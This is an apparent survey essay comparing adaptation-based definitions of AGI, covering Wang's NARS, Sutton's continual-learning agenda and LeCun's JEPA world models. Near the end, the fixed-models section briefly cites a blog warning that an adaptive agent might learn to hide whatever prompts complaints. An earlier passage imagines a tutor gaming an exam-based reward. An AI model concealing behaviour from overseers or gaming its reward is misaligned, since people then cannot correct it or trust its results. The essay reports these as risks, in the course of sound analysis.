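For Wang, adaptation means using past experience to predict the future and to divide limited resources among competing demands. It has to happen within the lifetime of one system, so the evolution of a species doesn't count. An adjustment is adaptive if it was reasonable given the system's experience, even though it may make things worse if the future turns out to be unlike the past.

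Wang's own program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), puts the definition into practice. It attaches two numbers to each belief. Where *w* is the amount of evidence about the belief and *w*⁺ is the amount that supports it, the usual formulas are:

frequency = *w*⁺ ÷ *w*

confidence = *w* ÷ (*w* + 1)

After seeing four swans, all white, NARS would assign the statement "swans are white" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8. If the fifth swan were black, the frequency would fall to 0.8 but the confidence would rise to about 0.83, because the system would have more evidence. Confidence never reaches 1, so new experience can always change a belief.

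The system's behaviour therefore depends on its history. NARS divides its time among tasks according to priorities based on experience, and works on each task with the relevant beliefs it selects at that moment. If someone asks it the same question twice, it may reason differently and give a different answer. Two identical copies of NARS would come to behave differently if one spent a year in a law office and the other in a garage. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book, Wang calls intelligence an "experience-driven form of adaptation" and notes that people's solutions to the same problem often change as they learn.

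Wang argues that skill at solving problems is not intelligence, partly because he sees no good way to decide which problems require intelligence. If all of them do, then every computer program is AI. If the only ones that do are those that only humans can solve, then a problem stops requiring intelligence as soon as a machine solves it. He also points out that a program can solve a problem by checking every possibility, which few people consider intelligent. Like Davis, he doubts that tests made for humans suit machines. People are born with similar abilities, so those who solve problems better have probably learned better, but this doesn't follow for computers, which start out with different abilities.

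Wang concludes that the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or an ordinary program, however impressive. A newly started copy of NARS has few skills, but it is intelligent because it can acquire them. But a fixed program is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and Wang advises against using NARS for a job that already has an efficient solution.

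Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in their reply *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people apply the word "intelligence" to animals and human experts. This is a good suggestion. Wang says that one system can be more intelligent than another by adapting more efficiently, but we can only measure this by looking at how well the system does something. A learner that changed its beliefs after every experience but never got better at anything would be a poor example of intelligence.

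### Constructivist AI and the artificial scientist

Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University, shares much of Wang's view. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), he praised Wang's definition for its compactness and used the title to add a qualification about the system's own discretion in how it adapts. In papers from 2009 onwards, he argued that a general intelligence would have too many interacting parts for engineers to design and join by hand. In what he calls constructivist AI, engineers would write only a small starting program, and the system would build and reorganise the rest of itself from experience.

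Thórisson also worked with Wang and others on cumulative learning, in which a system fits new information into its existing knowledge as the information arrives, and uses that knowledge to learn more. It must do this without damaging earlier skills, so cumulative learning includes everything that continual learning requires. Someone who studies Italian and then Spanish shows continual learning if she still speaks Italian afterwards, and cumulative learning if knowing Italian also made Spanish easier to learn.

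AERA, the system that Thórisson and his colleagues built on these principles, writes and revises its own programs. In an experiment reported in 2014, the system watched two people hold mock television interviews about recycling. The researchers gave it a small set of concepts and the speakers' general goals, but no grammar. It learned to communicate in that setting with a vocabulary of about 100 words.

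In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett, a researcher at the Australian National University, builds on Wang's definition and defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. He chose this standard because an artificial scientist would have to decide what to investigate, then plan and carry out useful experiments. It would also need to learn what causes what, and to balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already has. Research is a good test of adaptation because scientists work on questions that nobody has prepared them to answer. But most people aren't scientists, so this standard is higher than ordinary human ability.

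Bennett objects to measuring the intelligence of software on its own, because the hardware turns a program into behaviour and the environment determines whether that behaviour succeeds. He writes this as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ the hardware and *f*₃ the environment. For example, a program that steers a robot well on carpet may fail on ice. He calls the idea of a separate software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes' division between mind and body, and thinks that both Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's depend on it.

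Bennett therefore compares whole systems, and counts system A as more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can and at least one more. This avoids arguments over how to weight the tasks, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If one robot can cook and sew and another can cook and drive, neither is more adaptable. The comparison also brings his definition closer to a competence definition, because it depends on the tasks a system can complete. He keeps the link to learning by including how much data and energy a system needs to adapt.

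Bennett also offers a theory of what makes a system adapt well. Many researchers prefer the simplest rule that fits the evidence, but he prefers the "weakest", meaning the one that rules out least while still meeting the requirements. Someone who has to be at work by nine could follow the rule "take the 8:15 bus" or the rule "take any transport that arrives before nine". The second rule is longer but weaker, so it still works when the bus breaks down. In experiments with binary arithmetic, a very small kind of problem, choosing the weakest rule improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500% over choosing the simplest.

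### The argument for development

Like Morris and colleagues in their case for requiring learning, these researchers start from the premise that developers can't prepare a system for every task. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) argues that the intelligence in narrow AI is the programmer's. A general system has to adapt to changing circumstances and goals by itself, so its generality must lie in how it acquires abilities.

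On this view, hard skills also depend on easier ones. Lungarella and Gomez describe how experience builds up common sense, which then supports more complex reasoning, a process that the philosopher Andy Clark called "cognitive incrementalism". What a system can learn next therefore depends on what it has kept from earlier learning. If it loses the results of each lesson, it is limited to skills it can learn in one go.

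The first part gives a strong reason to require some ability to learn. It is less clear that this learning must produce every skill, because a developer can prepare a system for tasks that nobody listed. A model trained on a huge variety of text may handle an unusual request without learning anything lasting from it. The second part shows that a system needs a foundation for advanced skills, but not that it must build that foundation itself, since someone could copy it from another machine. Together, the two parts make a good case that a general system must be able to build on what it has, and a weaker case that it must have started out like a child.

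Some writers require more than accumulation. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) contrasts Pei Wang's view with David Weaver Weinbaum's "open-ended intelligence", which must maintain itself as an individual and also be able to turn into something beyond its present nature. Pei Wang allows for such a transformation as a possible result of adaptation but does not require it. *AGI as Second Being* (2025), a philosophical paper by Maijunxian Wang and Ran Ji, requires a system to be answerable for its own history. A student who says on Monday that the Earth is round and on Tuesday that it is flat, and cannot explain the change, does not understand the subject. She would show understanding if she explained that she had since learned that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles. This is a useful test of understanding, but Pei Wang's definition does not require a system to explain such changes.

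### Objections to the developmental view

Human infants start with much more than the nearly blank notebook to which Turing compared a child's brain. Psychologists think that people have core knowledge from a very early age, such as the expectation that objects persist. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that learns as a child's does, so creating the initial state may be the hardest part of the programmer's job.

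This is a serious problem for Turing's hope that the child program would be easy to write, but it weakens the definition much less. Turing himself considered building in a complete system of logical inference. In NARS, Wang builds in the grammar, the rules of inference and the routines that control them, and leaves the system to acquire most of its beliefs, goals and skills. Supporters of development can accept any amount of built-in machinery for learning, as long as the designers don't build in the solutions to particular tasks. But it is hard to separate the two. A built-in expectation that objects persist helps a child learn, but it also gives her a fact about the world that she didn't have to discover.

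A second objection is that development may be one way to become intelligent without being part of what intelligence is. Suppose somebody assembled an exact copy of an educated adult a minute ago. The copy would have had no childhood, but it could talk, work and learn as well as the original, so it would be strange to call only the original intelligent. Wang argues against copying the brain by pointing out that flying and flying as a bird does are different goals, and a critic could make the same argument against copying childhood.

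Wang's definition survives this objection because it concerns what a system can do with its experience from now on. The copy can adapt as well as the original, so it is equally intelligent. The objection is more damaging to Weng and colleagues, who endorse the stronger claim that a machine needs autonomous mental development to be truly intelligent. They could answer that development never stops, so a copy that keeps developing also qualifies, but that would mean giving up the idea that a machine must go through an infancy.

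Another difficulty for the developmental view is that the machines built on it have shown only modest skills. In one set of experiments, Weng reported results on four tasks: navigating by sight, finding objects, turning to look at them, and beginning to reach for them. These are difficult for robots, but infants learn them early. AERA's 100 words and the play mat in Paris are similarly modest. Meanwhile, large networks trained on enormous amounts of data have won gold medals at olympiads.

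Bennett replies that this approach owes part of its success to hardware. Chips developed for computer-game graphics do many calculations at once, which happens to suit large neural networks much better than step-by-step reasoning. He also argued in 2025 that scaled-up models such as GPT-4 "struggle with novelty and always will". The point about hardware is reasonable, but GPT-6 Astra's strong results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games count against the second claim if he meant it to cover those models' successors. Bennett could answer that recent models are a different kind, because he already regarded OpenAI's o3, an earlier reasoning model, as a hybrid of two methods.

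The poor results are evidence against Turing's hope that development would be the quickest way to build a capable machine, but not against development as a standard, because a standard can be right even if nobody has met it. Goertzel used such a standard in 2023, when he guessed that AI could make perhaps 80% of people's jobs obsolete without being an AGI. On Nilsson's employment test, a system that could do all those jobs would be most of the way to being an AGI.

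Neither Goertzel nor Bach has adopted the competence view since then. In September 2026, Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", so he attaches no special significance to matching people. Bach, who objects to how much text models need, also expects a truly intelligent system to be "much more compact than us" and to answer a simple query without vast amounts of computing power. His complaint is mainly about efficiency, and a machine could be efficient without ever building one skill on another. A machine that developed slowly over twenty years, as people do, could satisfy Wang but still be too inefficient for Bach.

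## AGI as continual learning from experience

Since 2025, the demand that machines keep learning has come mainly from researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can improve by trial and error. They care less than the developmental researchers about how a machine begins. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found the field, doesn't mind if a machine starts with a great deal of knowledge, but he objects that language models stop learning once people start to use them. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that he calls them a "dead end" for superintelligence and thinks true AI depends on agents that keep learning after release.

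### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning uses the same cycle of observation, action and reward as Legg and Hutter's measure. The agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward in future. Suppose a program sends a delivery van either along a canal or around a ring road, and earns more reward for shorter trips. It expects the canal to take 20 minutes and the ring road 25, so it chooses the canal. After each trip it updates its estimate:

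new estimate = old estimate + step size × (actual time − old estimate)

With a step size of 0.1, a trip of 30 minutes raises the canal estimate from 20 to 21. If roadworks make every trip take 30 minutes, the estimate passes 25 after the seventh trip, and the program switches to the ring road. It also has to try the canal again occasionally, or its estimate will stay too high after the roadworks end. With a step size of zero, the estimate would never change, and the program would keep using the canal. A model with fixed weights similarly fails to adapt, unless something in its context makes up for the lack of updates.

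### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicted that agents would soon learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. They argue that human data limit how capable agents can become. Developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the data that could improve a strong model, and no existing data contain the theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. In their view, an agent's own experience has no such limit, because a stronger agent attempts harder tasks and so generates more useful data.

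Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more using software that checks proofs. This is good evidence that a machine can go far beyond the human examples it starts with. But AlphaProof did most of its learning before the contest, and the real world has no software that checks every step. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents mastered many games but did not move from simulations with one clear reward to open-ended problems.

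They want an agent to have one long stream of experience instead of a series of short conversations. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and change its advice when the old advice didn't work. It could also accept a short-term drawback, such as a tiring week of training, for the sake of a later benefit. They also want the agent to act on the world directly as well as through conversation, for example by running code or operating a telescope.

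Silver and Sutton argue that an agent's rewards should come from the consequences of its actions. Developers often train models on people's opinions of an answer before anyone has tried it. Someone who reads a cake recipe may mark it down because it looks odd, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton count the eater's report as a "grounded" reward, even though it comes from a human, because it measures a result.

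No single measurement captures what a user wants, so they suggest a separate network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then adjust the combination according to how satisfied the user is. This would correct many mistakes, but only those the user notices. An AI tutor rewarded for Spanish exam results might teach exam technique, and a student pleased with her marks might not realise for some time that she could hardly hold a conversation.

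Silver and Sutton also expect agents to stop reasoning only in human ways. They write that an agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People got beyond such ideas by testing them against the world, and an agent could do the same with a world model that it corrects whenever a prediction fails. They also think there must be more efficient languages for thought than human ones. This history is a strong argument for letting agents run experiments, but a weaker one for abandoning human language, since the scientists who overturned the old ideas used human language to think and argue.

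In their essay, Silver and Sutton credit language models with "a sweeping level of generality" but say they lack the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Someone could accept both claims and still call a fixed model generally intelligent, so the view that general intelligence requires continual learning from experience needs a further argument.

### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton also argues for the "big world hypothesis", which he developed with his former student Khurram Javed. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton calls this obvious because the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that two equally complex systems could not fully model each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best one depends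 on which part of the world the agent is in.

Suppose a program has room for only one number, its estimate of how long a van takes to drive a mile. A mile takes 6 minutes in the city and 2 in the country. A fixed estimate of 4 is always wrong by 2 minutes, while a program that keeps adjusting its estimate will be nearly right after a few miles in either place. The program has to keep learning, even though neither place changes, because it cannot store both times.

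*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalises this idea mathematically by treating the agent as part of its environment, which must then have more capacity than the agent. It proposes a measure of an agent's ability to keep adapting its behaviour, called interactivity, which is based on the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter's K.

The argument is strongest for small agents. The van program would not need to keep learning if it could store two numbers and tell the city from the country. A large model can store a huge number of such cases, so the argument's strength there depends on how much of what users need lies outside them. Some of it certainly does, such as what a particular client will decide next month, which no amount of training could teach a model.

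The argument also leaves open how an agent should adapt. A footnote in Silver and Sutton's essay allows adaptation "by any means", including within the context. Sutton was stricter in the Sequoia interview. When the interviewer pointed out that assistants store memories and learn in context, he replied that their weights never change.

Sutton and Javed also use the hypothesis to argue against synthetic data, which developers generate with software when human data run short. Sutton says any program that generates such data describes a much smaller world than the real one. Their interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that this takes large teams of engineers to correct the simulator whenever it differs from the real world. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.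 That would be cheaper if it worked, but simulators corrected by engineers are already known to work.

### Sutton's OaK architecture

OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, is Sutton's design for an agent of this kind. An option, in reinforcement learning, is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach the door. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, the agent starts with no specific knowledge and learns everything from experience. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk Sutton gave in 2025, adds that every part of it learns continually. It would form its own abstractions in five steps, which MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, listed when it announced his lecture. A kitchen robot might go through them like this:

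1. It creates a new feature, such as "the drawer is open".
2. It sets itself the problem of making that feature true.
3. It learns to solve the problem by pulling the handle.
4. It learns a model of the solution, for example that it takes three seconds and brings the spoons within reach.
5. It uses the model to plan, so when someone asks for a spoon, it can treat opening the drawer as a single step.

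Later features could build on this one, which would make the robot's learning cumulative in Thórisson's sense.

So far, OaK is mostly a plan. Sutton told Sequoia that he and Javed had "a vision and inklings" of how to carry out all the steps. He also said that nobody in the field had yet built a system that learned a model and then planned with it, but Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind had done so with MuZero, which learned models of Go, chess and Atari games and used them to plan. Javed made the narrower claim that no system had done this with abstractions it had discovered for itself.

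### People learn their jobs after they start them

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about the term AGI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the term had caught on as a reaction to narrow AI. People wanted a machine that could do everything, and pre-training seemed like a way to build one because more of it made a model better at almost everything. But Sutskever said these ideas "overshot the target", because a human being is not an AGI in this sense. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they rely on continual learning instead.

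He therefore imagines a new superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who is an excellent student but doesn't know much. Its developer would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn by trial and error. Sutskever agreed with Patel's suggestion that this meant a mind that can learn every job, unlike the Charter's AGI, which can already do every job.

His argument counts against any definition that no person could meet, which probably includes Morris and colleagues' grid. It has less force against Legg's definition, which includes learning a new job. A machine also needn't share our reasons for specialising. People don't have time to train for every job before they start work, but a developer can train one model on thousands of jobs at once.

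Patel (2025) bases his own argument on his attempts to use models at work. In June 2025, he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become extremely good because they noticed small things for themselves and thought about what his audience liked. A model often improved after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

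He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. Nobody will learn to play that way, however good the notes become. He estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

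Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular job) and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems. In his view, people also learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree and says models are improving at both. He also thought models usually failed at software engineering for other reasons, such as getting confused. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, remarks in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, "it's done". A tool that never improves may be good enough for a routine task.

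In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), Patel noted that developers were paying for practice environments that teach models to browse the web or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. The claim about AGI assumes that AGI has to learn on the job, which is the point in dispute. The claim that the training is pointless is also doubtful, since training gives every copy of a model the skill from its first day. Patel expected gradual progress, with early versions of continual learning arriving within a year and human-level continual learning taking another five to ten.

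### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Developers could keep training a model after release, but Javed says updating the whole model on one new example damages what it already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights contribute to many abilities.

Suppose a small network predicts how many minutes late a train will be by adding a weight for rain to a weight for Sundays. It has learned that rain causes a delay of 10 minutes. It is then trained on rainy Sundays, when trains run on time. Training reduces the error by changing both weights equally, which makes the prediction for rainy Mondays wrong.

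| | Rain weight | Sunday weight | Prediction, rainy Monday | Prediction, rainy Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new lesson | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After, with equal step sizes | 5 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| After, with a tiny step size for rain | 10 | −10 | 10 | 0 |

The last row illustrates part of Sutton's solution to forgetting, which he calls "totally curable" if each weight has its own step size. Learning something new would then leave most of the network almost unchanged. Because the network would also have to learn the step sizes, Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from the start rather than add the method to an existing one.

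Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and their colleagues at the University of Alberta showed this in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They gave a network a long series of tasks using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network learned to distinguish two kinds of object, using 600 pictures of each, and was tested on new pictures of both before moving on to another pair. Forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower the scores, because each test covered only the latest pair. Yet in one set of results, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model.

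Their remedy, continual backpropagation, works like ordinary training but keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with new ones that have random weights. Ordinary training introduces random weights only at the start, and Sutton says that training gradually uses up the variety they provide. With the new method, the network kept learning over thousands of tasks. But the network was tiny compared with a language model, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that the method would solve it in today's systems.

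Researchers have since reduced forgetting in language models. In 2025 Jessy Lin and her colleagues at Meta gave a model a large bank of memory slots and taught it new facts by changing only the slots most specific to those facts. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they taught a model the same facts by updating all its weights. During the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof continued training on variations it generated of the contest problems.

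Some products also update their weights while people are using them. Javed's example is Cursor, a code editor with a model that suggests what to type next. As he understands it, the company collects data from many users and updates the model on a large batch of it, which does less damage than learning from one example at a time. He counts this as continual learning but complains that he can't teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people". An autocomplete model is still narrow however often its weights change, so continual learning alone can't be enough for general intelligence.

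### The case for fixed models

The main reply to Sutton is that a system can gather its experience in training, and the developer can then copy it for everyone. Greenblatt expects this "learn once deploy many" approach to make up for a lot of inefficient learning. Sutton also expects people to copy trained robots instead of teaching each one from the beginning, but he wants the copies to keep learning. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet. A robot that no longer learns would depend on its developer to retrain it if a sensor broke. That might not take long if thousands of robots had the same fault, but a developer is unlikely to retrain a model for one podcaster's taste in clips.

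Henry Molaison's case is a counterexample to the strict claim that general intelligence requires continual learning. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories, yet he still scored above average on an intelligence test. It would be odd to say he was no longer intelligent. But he couldn't live independently, so his case is weaker evidence against a definition based on whether a system could do a person's work over several years.

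Models that start from human data have also kept improving. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress "driven solely by supervised learning from human data" was slowing. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score is weak evidence against this, because developers now also train models by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, which Silver and Sutton count as learning from experience. The improvement is stronger evidence against Sutton's "dead end" claim, because models have become so capable even though their weights don't change during use.

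Safety tests before release are less informative if a system keeps learning afterwards, especially if each copy learns from its own user. Batch updates are easier to manage because the developer can test each one before releasing it. Sutton acknowledges that developers keep a model's knowledge correct by checking it and then freezing the weights. A mind that keeps changing needs another way to stay coherent, and he calls building one his company's biggest ambition.

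Silver and Sutton accept that agents with long-term goals would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that non-human reasoning might be harder to interpret. They answer that there are also risks in fixed systems, which can't adjust when hardware fails or a pandemic changes society. A learning agent could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour, and its reward could be corrected in response to their concern before the harm became severe. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that adaptation can also make a system better at pursuing a flawed objective. An agent might learn to hide whatever prompts complaints, for example. These risks matter for deciding whether to release such a system, but not for deciding whether it is generally intelligent.

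### What the new companies have published

Silver left Google DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in early 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Sonya Huang and Lin explain in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* why their firm, Sequoia, invested, and describe a "superlearner" that would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, without pre-training.

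Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab that July, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports. At the launch, Sutton called current deep learning "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. The founders hope to run a model with a trillion weights on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed admits that storing the weights alone would probably take more power than that with current technology.

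Silver and Sutton wrote their essay together, but the two companies differ on important points. Ineffable plans to do without pre-training, while Javed has no objection to it. Ineffable has also advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", although Sutton considers any simulation of the world "microscopic".

Neither company has yet shown that its approach works at scale. FutureSearch found no paper, demonstration or benchmark from Ineffable after the company announced its new cofounders in September 2026, and its median forecast for Ineffable's first public technical result is November 2027. Oak Lab's founders rely on earlier academic work, including continual backpropagation, and Sutton hopes to have much better methods within a couple of years. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, and says this is why large companies with products to sell won't try the approach.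 If he is right, poor early results would not show whether the approach was wrong or just unfinished.

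## AGI as autonomous modelling of the world

Sutton's planned agent would learn a model of its environment and use it to plan. Other researchers go further and treat such a model as the core of intelligence. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an animal might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out several actions in the model and choose the best one without suffering the consequences of the others.

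Craik noted that a model doesn't have to look like the thing it represents. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was made of pulleys and levers, but it worked like the tides in the respects that mattered. People designed that machine to predict tides, and it could do nothing else. Yann LeCun and others want a machine that learns its own model of whatever it encounters.

### LeCun's architecture

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asks why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems were still less reliable after millions of simulated practice runs. He answers that the teenager already has a world model. She can predict, without having to crash first, that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast. He proposes a machine with six modules, which a kitchen robot might use to carry a full mug to the sink.

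| Module | What it does | In the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the state of the world from the sensors | Locates the mug and the sink |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of actions | Predicts how the water will move if the arm speeds up |
| Cost | Gives each state a number for how bad it is | Counts spilled water and lost time |
| Actor | Proposes actions and sends commands to the motors | Suggests ways to move the arm |
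| Short-term memory | Stores past and predicted states with their costs | Records the last movement and what it spilled |
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the task | Sets perception to track the mug and ignore the wallpaper |

The cost module has two parts. One works like pain or hunger, and LeCun wants it to stay fixed so that learning can't change the machine's basic drives. The other, the critic, learns to predict future costs, for example that a mug near the edge of a table often ends up on the floor.

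Suppose the robot's cost is one point for every second it takes and one for every 10 ml of water it spills. The perception module finds the mug, and the actor proposes carrying it to the sink in two seconds. Before the arm moves, the world model predicts what would happen and the cost module adds up the points. The actor then tries slower plans.

| Time for the move | Predicted spill | Predicted cost |
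|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 80 ml | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| 4 seconds | 10 ml | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 8 seconds | None | 8 + 0 = 8 |

The actor can calculate how a small change to the plan would change the cost, so it doesn't have to guess which plans to try. It adjusts the plan in the direction that lowers the cost, much as a training program adjusts weights. Once it has settled on a plan for about four seconds of movement, it carries out only the first part. The perception module then processes new sensor input and the cycle restarts, so the robot can change its plan if somebody steps in front of the sink. The memory stores the result for training the critic.

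Engineers have controlled machines this way for decades and call it model-predictive control. They usually wrote the model and the cost function themselves, whereas LeCun's machine would learn its model and part of its cost function.

Planning like this is slow, and the machine can plan only one complex task at a time because it has only one world model. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode in which the machine goes straight from perception to action. It learns to do this by imitating plans it made earlier, as a driver stops thinking about gear changes with practice.

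LeCun calls the configurator "the most mysterious" module. It is supposed to split a task into subgoals, but he leaves open how it could learn to do that. This is a large gap in a theory of general intelligence, because working out the steps is often the hardest part of an unfamiliar job.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun thinks training the world model may be the main obstacle to progress in AI. One method is to show a network the start of a video and train it to predict the pixels that follow. But much of what happens next is unpredictable. Suppose a white ball on a black table is equally likely to roll left or right, and the network has to predict the brightness of one pixel on each side, with 1 for white and 0 for black. If it predicts that the ball goes left, (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 1. If it predicts (0.5, 0.5),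 its error is always 0.5. Training therefore favours a picture of two grey balls, which matches neither outcome. Early video predictors produced blurry pictures for this reason.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, an encoder, turns the first part of the video into a list of numbers called a representation, and another does the same for the next part. A third network, the predictor, predicts the second representation from the first. Its error is the distance between the predicted and actual representations, with no comparison of pixels.

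The encoders can leave out details that are hard to predict and don't matter. When a car approaches a fork, the representations might record its position and speed but not the leaves on the trees. The predictor can take an extra input, *z*, to represent which road the car takes, perhaps 0 for left and 1 for right. Each value of *z* gives a definite prediction, so the predictor doesn't have to average the two outcomes.

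However, the encoders can trivially make the error zero by giving every video the same representation, such as a list of sevens. The predictor can then predict all sevens and always be right. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy in LeCun's paper, a method called VICReg, compares the representations of many videos. It requires each number in the list to vary from one video to the next, which rules out the list of sevens. It also penalises numbers that rise and fall together, because the encoder could otherwise meet the first requirement by repeating one useful number throughout the list. The information in the extra input *z* must also be limited, because otherwise *z* could supply the answer.

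### V-JEPA 2

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a large scale at Meta in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding patches of each clip and having the network predict the representations of the missing parts. To prevent collapse, they took the correct answers from a second encoder, whose weights were a slowly moving average of the first's, so that training could not reduce the error by adjusting the answers directly.

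The videos showed what happens in the world but not what a robot's movements would cause. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, along with the arm's movements. To give the system a task, they showed it a photograph of the desired result. It searched for movements whose predicted outcome had a representation close to that of the photograph.

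The researchers ran the model on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a controller that imitates recorded demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box. This is good evidence that watching video can greatly reduce how much robot practice a machine needs. But for these tasks, the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, so they did the work that LeCun assigns to the configurator.

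Predicting representations also saves time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the system planned each action in about 16 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes for a method that generated pixels. Sixteen seconds is still slow for tasks that require quick reactions.

### Planning at several levels, and AMI Labs

A person cannot plan a journey as a series of muscle movements. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. Anyone can predict that she will fetch flour, milk and eggs, but nobody can predict the exact path of her hands more than a moment ahead. LeCun therefore proposed stacking JEPAs, with the higher ones making less detailed predictions over longer periods. In 2022 he said it was an open question whether anyone could build and train such a stack.

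Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, have built small ones. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" must get through a maze using camera images. The top level plans a route, the middle level plans how to reach the next point on it, and the bottom level moves the legs. The ant succeeded in 18% of attempts with one level and 73% with three, which also used less computation. Nobody specified what the higher levels should ignore, but they kept the ant's position and lost most of the detail about its legs, which swing too quickly to predict far ahead. A planner with the same time steps but only one kind of representation did about half as well, so the abstraction itself seems to help.

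Adding a fourth level reduced the ant's success to 63%. Three levels did badly at pushing a block, probably because the short recordings left too little training data. The higher levels also discarded little detail in tasks that involved handling objects, where the fast and slow parts of the scene differed less in speed. The main tests were all in simulation, and the researchers chose the number of levels and the time step of each.

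LeCun is one of Zhang's co-authors. He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In July he told the RAISE conference that large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The company has published research but no product plans. In September its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

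Other groups are combining JEPAs with different methods. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a single model that can either act immediately or first use its predictions to compare possible actions, much like the two modes in LeCun's design.

### Learning without an engineer

V-JEPA 2 learned from video without human labels, but people made most of the decisions about its training. Assran and colleagues chose the video collections and adjusted by hand how often to sample each one. They removed unhelpful clips from a huge YouTube set, which raised average accuracy on their tests by 1.4 points. They also decided when to stop training it on these videos and start training it on robot data.

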